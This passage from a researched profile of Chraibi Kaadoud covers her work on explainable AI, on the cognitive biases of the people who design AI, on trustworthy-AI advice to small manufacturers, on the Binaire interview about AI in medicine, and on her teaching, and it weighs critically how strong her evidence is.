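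Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues give a similar definition in the power-station paper, citing the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. In his theory, an explanation answers a why-question, and every why-question implies a contrast. "Why did the boiler change state at noon?" may mean "why did it change rather than stay as it was?" or "why at noon rather than at ten?" A manager might instead want to know why this boiler changed and the one next to it did not. A correct answer to one of these questions can be useless to someone who asked another.

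This is a stronger claim than saying that experts and beginners need different levels of detail. The questionnaire is mainly relevant to the weaker claim, because it compared groups with different backgrounds but gave neither group a question to answer. IKE-XAI illustrates the stronger claim but doesn't test it. Its automata can help a researcher see when an agent stopped improving, but a child stuck on the fourth disk would learn little from them.

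### Can a clear explanation be wrong?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that, for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterward. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its users may not know which. She also disputed that readable models have to be less accurate, especially when the data consist of well-defined, meaningful variables.

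Adapting explanations to an audience can make this problem worse, because people may prefer a tidy diagram that misrepresents the model to an accurate but untidy one. IKE-XAI is particularly vulnerable because the LSTM approximates the agent's behaviour and the automaton approximates the LSTM, so an odd arrow in the diagram could come from the agent, the LSTM or the automaton. If such an agent controlled a boiler, Rudin's advice to use a controller whose rules the operators can read would be sound. The advice is less applicable when the aim is to study how a network or a child learns, because a readable substitute would be a different learner.

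The objection mostly doesn't apply to the power-station work, which involves no neural network and uses a clustering method that Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues describe as a transparent model. The work also shows why a transparent model may not be enough. Versions b and d display almost the same information about the same states, yet Company 2 was mostly neutral about b and positive about d. Researchers need to check that an explanation is faithful to the model, and if it is, they still need to ask which audience it suits.

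### Do tailored explanations help?

Another objection came from within Lab-STICC in 2024, when Bollaert and Coppin argued that explanations inspired by social science had brought less than hoped. Their argument is relevant to Chraibi Kaadoud's position because the idea of fitting an explanation to the listener's question and knowledge draws heavily on research into how people explain things to each other.

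Her results do little to answer the objection. The questionnaire shows that people have preferences, but not that anyone understood the boiler better with the version they preferred. It is also not strong evidence against tailored explanations, because the researchers designed the diagrams before they consulted the audience. A fairer test would give each technician and manager a real question. Some would get a diagram designed for their question and others a generic one, and the researchers would score how well they predicted the next state or spotted a fault. If the generic diagram worked as well, there would be little practical reason to tailor explanations.

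Such tests matter because the field has not agreed on any method, as CNIL noted in its July 2025 series. This is partly to be expected if explanations depend on their audience, since no single method could suit everyone. But researchers can also use this dependence to excuse failure, because they can always blame a disappointing result on the wrong audience. To prevent this, they would have to name the audience, its question and the measure of success before the study begins.

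## Responsible AI: designers' biases, advice to companies and public writing, 2021–2026

Chraibi Kaadoud's research on explanation concerns people who have to understand an AI system. From 2021 she also studied the judgement of the people who build such systems, and she later advised companies. She brings some of the same questions to readers and students outside research by writing and editing for Binaire and by teaching.

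### Designers' judgement as a source of bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement. Discussions of unfair AI usually start with the data. A hiring program trained on a company's past decisions, for instance, can learn the prejudices behind them. But people also decide what the program should predict, which data to collect and when the results are good enough, and cognitive biases can affect all of these decisions.

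Cazes, Franiatte and colleagues (2021), with Chraibi Kaadoud as last author, argue in *Evaluation of the sensitivity of cognitive biases in the design of artificial intelligence* that current remedies are mostly technical and neglect this human side. One such remedy is AI Fairness 360, a toolkit that IBM researchers released in 2018. It measures whether a model treats groups differently and can adjust the data or the model to reduce the gap. It cannot help a team that never recorded which group people belong to, or never thought to compare the groups.

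The study covers three biases. One, conformity bias, is the tendency to go along with a group against one's own judgement. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, people compared the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same plainly wrong answer. They repeated that answer about a third of the time. In an AI team, a junior engineer might suspect that a dataset leaves out night-shift workers but say nothing because three senior colleagues have approved it.

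Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Peter Wason demonstrated it in 1960 by telling people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asking them to find it by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried only triples that fitted the guess. The rule was just that the numbers increased, which they could have discovered by trying 1, 2, 3. A developer who is sure a model works can make the same mistake by testing it only on the kind of case it was built for.

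Illusory correlation means seeing a link that isn't there. In 1967 Loren and Jean Chapman showed students drawings by supposed psychiatric patients, each with a description of the patient's symptoms. The Chapmans had paired them so that the drawings and symptoms were unrelated, yet the students reported that suspicious patients drew unusual eyes, as practising clinicians also believed. A designer might be equally convinced that gaps in a CV signal unreliability. A learning algorithm could discard this belief if the data didn't support it, but the belief becomes part of the system if the designer writes it into a rule or uses it to label the training examples.

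### What designers believe about their own biases

Cazes and colleagues studied whether designers know that their biases affect what they produce. In the first results, participants believed that all three biases studied affected their decisions. The team calls the study a "pre-experimentation", and the abstract doesn't say how many people took part. The paper appeared at a French conference for young researchers, held online in July 2021. AfIA (2021), the French association for AI, describes the conference in its bulletin as a place to present preliminary work, although three members of the programme committee reviewed each long submission.

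The result is a little surprising, because in 2002 Emily Pronin and colleagues found that people tend to consider themselves less biased than others, a pattern they named the "bias blind spot". AI designers may be more candid than most people, or they may have read more about bias. The question itself may also have influenced their answers, since it is awkward to claim immunity to conformity bias just after having it explained.

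Designers can believe they are biased without noticing it when they make a decision, and neither the belief nor the noticing shows that the bias affected the finished system. To show that it did, researchers would have to give several teams the same brief and data, vary one factor between them, such as a senior colleague's opinion, and compare the systems they build.

Some experiments have come close. In 2020 Johansen, Pedersen and Johansen tested whether metaphors from programmers' cultural background and working environment carried over into their programs, and found that they influenced the programmers' choices. The IPU, the international organisation of national parliaments, notes in its material on AI risks that controlled laboratory studies have found harmful effects of particular biases on software development, including on the number of defects and the originality of designs. The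 2021 paper's general premise is therefore reasonable, though its own results give little evidence of how strongly these biases affect AI systems.

### A mind map for AI professionals

Two years later, Chraibi Kaadoud supervised an attempt to address the problem. *Assessing the Impact of Cognitive Biases in AI Project Development* (Bernault, Juan and colleagues, 2023) presents a mind map of how cognitive biases can affect each stage of an AI project. Sara Juan and Chloé Bernault designed and carried out the experiments. Chraibi Kaadoud contributed to the experimental design, the literature search and the writing.

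The mind map covers the three biases from 2021 and three more, which the abstract names but doesn't define:

- Measurement bias usually arises when a team uses something easy to count in place of what it wants to know. If a factory counts repair requests to measure faults, it will miss machines whose operators fix them without telling anyone.
- Presentation bias comes from the way information is displayed. A manager who sees 98% accuracy in large green figures may never open the page showing that the program misses most cracks in one rare part.
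- Normality bias is commonly the assumption that things will go on as usual. A team may have no plan for switching a system off because it has never yet failed badly.

The list mixes purely mental errors, such as confirmation bias, with other kinds of bias, such as measurement bias and presentation bias. A 2021 survey of bias in machine learning by Mehrabi and colleagues, which Bernault and colleagues cite, places measurement bias among the problems that pass from data to algorithms, and presentation bias among those that pass from algorithms to users. The mix is probably an advantage in a practical tool, since a project team needs to catch the faulty repair count whatever it is called. But it makes the tool a less exact test of the claim that designers' cognition is a separate and neglected source of bias.

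Bernault and colleagues tested the mind map with semi-structured interviews, which combine prepared questions with follow-ups, and with questionnaires based on the Technology Acceptance Model. The information-systems researcher Fred Davis introduced this model in the 1980s. It predicts whether people will adopt a tool based on how useful and easy to use they think it is. Respondents typically rate their agreement with statements such as "Using this tool would improve my job performance".

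Most participants said the tool had made them more aware of cognitive biases in their work. Bernault and colleagues also report that the mind map "would improve" the quality of participants' decisions, their confidence and their satisfaction with the work. The professionals suggested uses for it, such as showing it to new employees or making a habit of questioning their own decisions.

"Would improve" describes what respondents to the questionnaire expected from the tool, and the abstract reports no comparison of decisions made with and without it. A professional who enjoyed the interview and found the diagram interesting could sincerely expect to make better decisions and then decide as before. The finding about confidence could even be a bad sign, because a map that made people surer of their decisions without making those decisions better would do harm.

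Bernault and colleagues cite a 2011 article in *Harvard Business Review* in which Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony argue that knowing about biases does little to help people overcome their own. The three recommend that executives use a checklist to look for bias in other people's proposals, where it is easier to see. This suggests a different use for the mind map, in which someone outside the project goes through it with the team before each stage is approved. That would depend less on individual engineers noticing their own biases.

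A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could plant several flaws in the plan for an AI project, such as a misleading measure or a test set that contains only easy cases, then ask some professionals to review the plan with the mind map and others with a general checklist of the same length. If the first group found more of the flaws without raising more false alarms, that would be evidence that the mind map helps. The results would be useful well beyond this project, because a mapping study by Mohanani and colleagues, which reviewed 65 articles on cognitive biases in software engineering, found little research on ways to reduce them.

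Since the interviews, many developers have started using language models to help write software. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) sorts 90 biases relevant to this work into 15 categories agreed with experts in cognitive science. Some resemble those in the mind map. One category covers believing a model's information because it matches what the developer already thought, and another covers seeing meaningful links that do not exist.

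Other biases concern the assistant itself. Developers may credit it with human intentions, or accept code that works now despite its long-term drawbacks. They may also judge the same code excellent when compared with a beginner's and poor when compared with a senior engineer's. A mind map organised by project stage could still help them, but it would need a branch for deciding whether to accept the model's code.

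### Trustworthy AI for small manufacturers

At the innovation hub Dihnamic, Chraibi Kaadoud's task was to turn ideas about responsible AI into services that companies could use. On Malt, she says she coordinated 13 institutional partners on trustworthy AI, which included monitoring and reporting on their AI ethics work. She also ran a group of experts from several disciplines.

The services were for small and medium-sized manufacturers in Nouvelle-Aquitaine, the region around Bordeaux. They included advice, help with strategy and proofs of concept, which are small trials to test whether an idea can work. Firms of this size seldom employ anyone to think about AI ethics. If such a firm buys a program to inspect parts, its managers have to judge the supplier's claims themselves. They may not know to ask what data the supplier used or who is responsible when the program misses a faulty part.

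She says her main achievements in the post include a trustworthy-AI charter to guide innovation in small firms, three publications, a scientific event she helped organise and three-day AI training courses. In her last month there, she organised a "month of trustworthy AI" for October 2025. She also organised a three-day workshop, *Journées IA de confiance*.

According to the directory The Org, her job title included the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and she worked on its implementation. The Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for those it classes as high-risk, and places few obligations on most other systems. An AI system that a manufacturer uses to select job applicants is high-risk, but one that predicts when a bearing will wear out would normally not be.

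A charter can therefore set requirements that the law does not. The Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct for systems outside the high-risk category, and much of a small factory's AI is likely to fall outside it. The bearing program may be lawful and still be unreliable, or technicians may be unable to question it. However, a charter binds only the firms that choose to follow it, and its value depends on how specific it is. A firm could promise to "keep humans in control" without changing how it works, but it would have to change if it committed to naming the person who can stop the inspection program and recording each time that person overrules it. Chraibi Kaadoud's profile mentions the charter but does not list its commitments, so it is unclear from the profile how specific they are.

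The profile is also an advertisement for her freelance work, and the achievements it lists are things she produced or organised, which don't show their effect on companies. Better evidence of that effect would be the number of firms that adopted the charter and examples of products they altered, delayed or abandoned because of it.

### Binaire and an interview about AI in medicine

Binaire presents itself as a blog for understanding the issues raised by digital technology. Its contributors are often researchers who explain their own subject to non-specialists. For example, IRIF (2019), a computer-science research institute in Paris, announced that its former student Fabian Reiter had written a short Binaire article explaining parts of his doctoral thesis.

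The blog covers a wide range of subjects. In February 2022 it published an interview with Alexandra Elbakyan, the founder of Sci-Hub, a free repository of research papers, and an article on how opponents of mask-wearing used public-health data. It also published an explanation of the metaverse in collaboration with The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public. Posts usually begin with a short signed introduction on who the contributor is and why the subject is interesting.

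IPIE describes Chraibi Kaadoud as both an author and an editor at Binaire. As an editor, she signed the introduction to an interview Binaire published the same month, *Intelligence artificielle en médecine* (2022), with Thierry Viéville and Pascal Guitton. The three call interpretability and explainability promising areas of research for demystifying AI, and ask what these contribute to trust between an AI system and a medical practitioner. The answers and opinions are those of Masrour Makaremi, an orthodontist who was then also finishing a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at the University of Bordeaux.

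Makaremi wants AI to make experts better at their work, and he thinks the main difficulty is connecting an expert's way of thinking to the computer's calculations. He gives the example of a strong chess player, who looks at a board, recognises a familiar pattern and soon sees a good move. If the player gets the same information as a list of codes, they will probably answer more slowly and perhaps less well.

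The example suits a general reader, and it fits the answers to the power-station questionnaire, where presentation also affected how people judged much the same information.

Makaremi concludes that practitioners should take part from the start of a project, and continuously rather than at a monthly meeting. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the power-station study. Makaremi had set up a small AI research team inside his clinic so that it could talk to doctors, nurses and assistants every day. Few clinics could afford this, and working so closely carries a risk that the interview does not cover. A team that works every day beside one enthusiastic expert may find it hard to tell him that his idea is wrong, and conformity bias would be expected in that situation.

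He is most interested in interpretability as a means of discovery. His example is a saliency map, an image that highlights the areas that most influence a network's output. He made it from 1,500 side-view X-rays of patients whose lower jaw sits too far back, and uses it to study how this condition relates to the shape of the whole skull. He thinks networks should change from a black box into a "tool-box" for the practitioner's own thinking.

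Chraibi Kaadoud's papers express the same hope. But a highlighted area may reflect an incidental detail of how the clinic took the X-rays rather than an anatomical relationship. The map can also misrepresent the network itself. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned values with random ones and found that some saliency methods still produced much the same picture. Makaremi used a different technique, so the result doesn't discredit his map, but it is a good reason to run the same check before drawing anatomical conclusions.

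In the interview, Makaremi also uses "interpretability" and "explainability", the field's two main terms, differently from Chraibi Kaadoud's 2019 paper. In the paper, explainability is the more demanding of the two. For Makaremi, interpretability goes further because it can reveal new knowledge, while explainability only lets him validate the system's behaviour. Anyone who reads both could easily be confused. As an editor, Chraibi Kaadoud was right to let the guest use his own terms, but a sentence in the introduction about the disagreement would have helped.

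Apart from the chess example, the piece is demanding to read. It refers to cephalometric tracings, the measurements orthodontists make on skull X-rays, without really explaining them, and a caption names the saliency technique without describing how it works. A dentist or a student of AI could follow most of it, but a patient who wanted to know whether to trust an AI-assisted diagnosis would get less from it, partly because the questions concern the practitioner's trust. The exception is a question about a cardiologist's warning in *Le Monde* on the growing role of digital technology between carers and patients. Makaremi welcomes the worry as a healthy challenge but remains optimistic, arguing that people look for human contact most where there is most technology.

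### Teaching and access to computing

Chraibi Kaadoud's AI teaching includes ethics, bias and data ethics, according to IPIE. It also calls her a Google Women Techmakers Ambassador, which is a volunteer role in a programme that supports women in technology. She says she wants to make science and technology accessible to all, so that everyone can play an active part in their own digital environment, and she hopes for "more inclusive and ethical computing".

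Inclusion and ethics are also connected in the research on designers. Bernault and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on gender bias in AI by Susan Leavy, who argues that machine learning needs more diversity among its developers. The reasoning is that people with similar backgrounds are likely to share blind spots. This is plausible, but conformity bias limits how far recruitment alone can help. A woman who joins a team of nine men may notice a problem that they have missed and still keep quiet, so the team also needs to make it easy to object.

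Her freelance services on Malt include workshops on AI literacy and advice on AI ethics and governance. Some of her prospective clients are companies that want to persuade employees and other stakeholders to accept their use of AI. That aim can conflict with helping people judge an AI system for themselves, because a workshop that teaches this well might give some employees better reasons to object to their company's plans.
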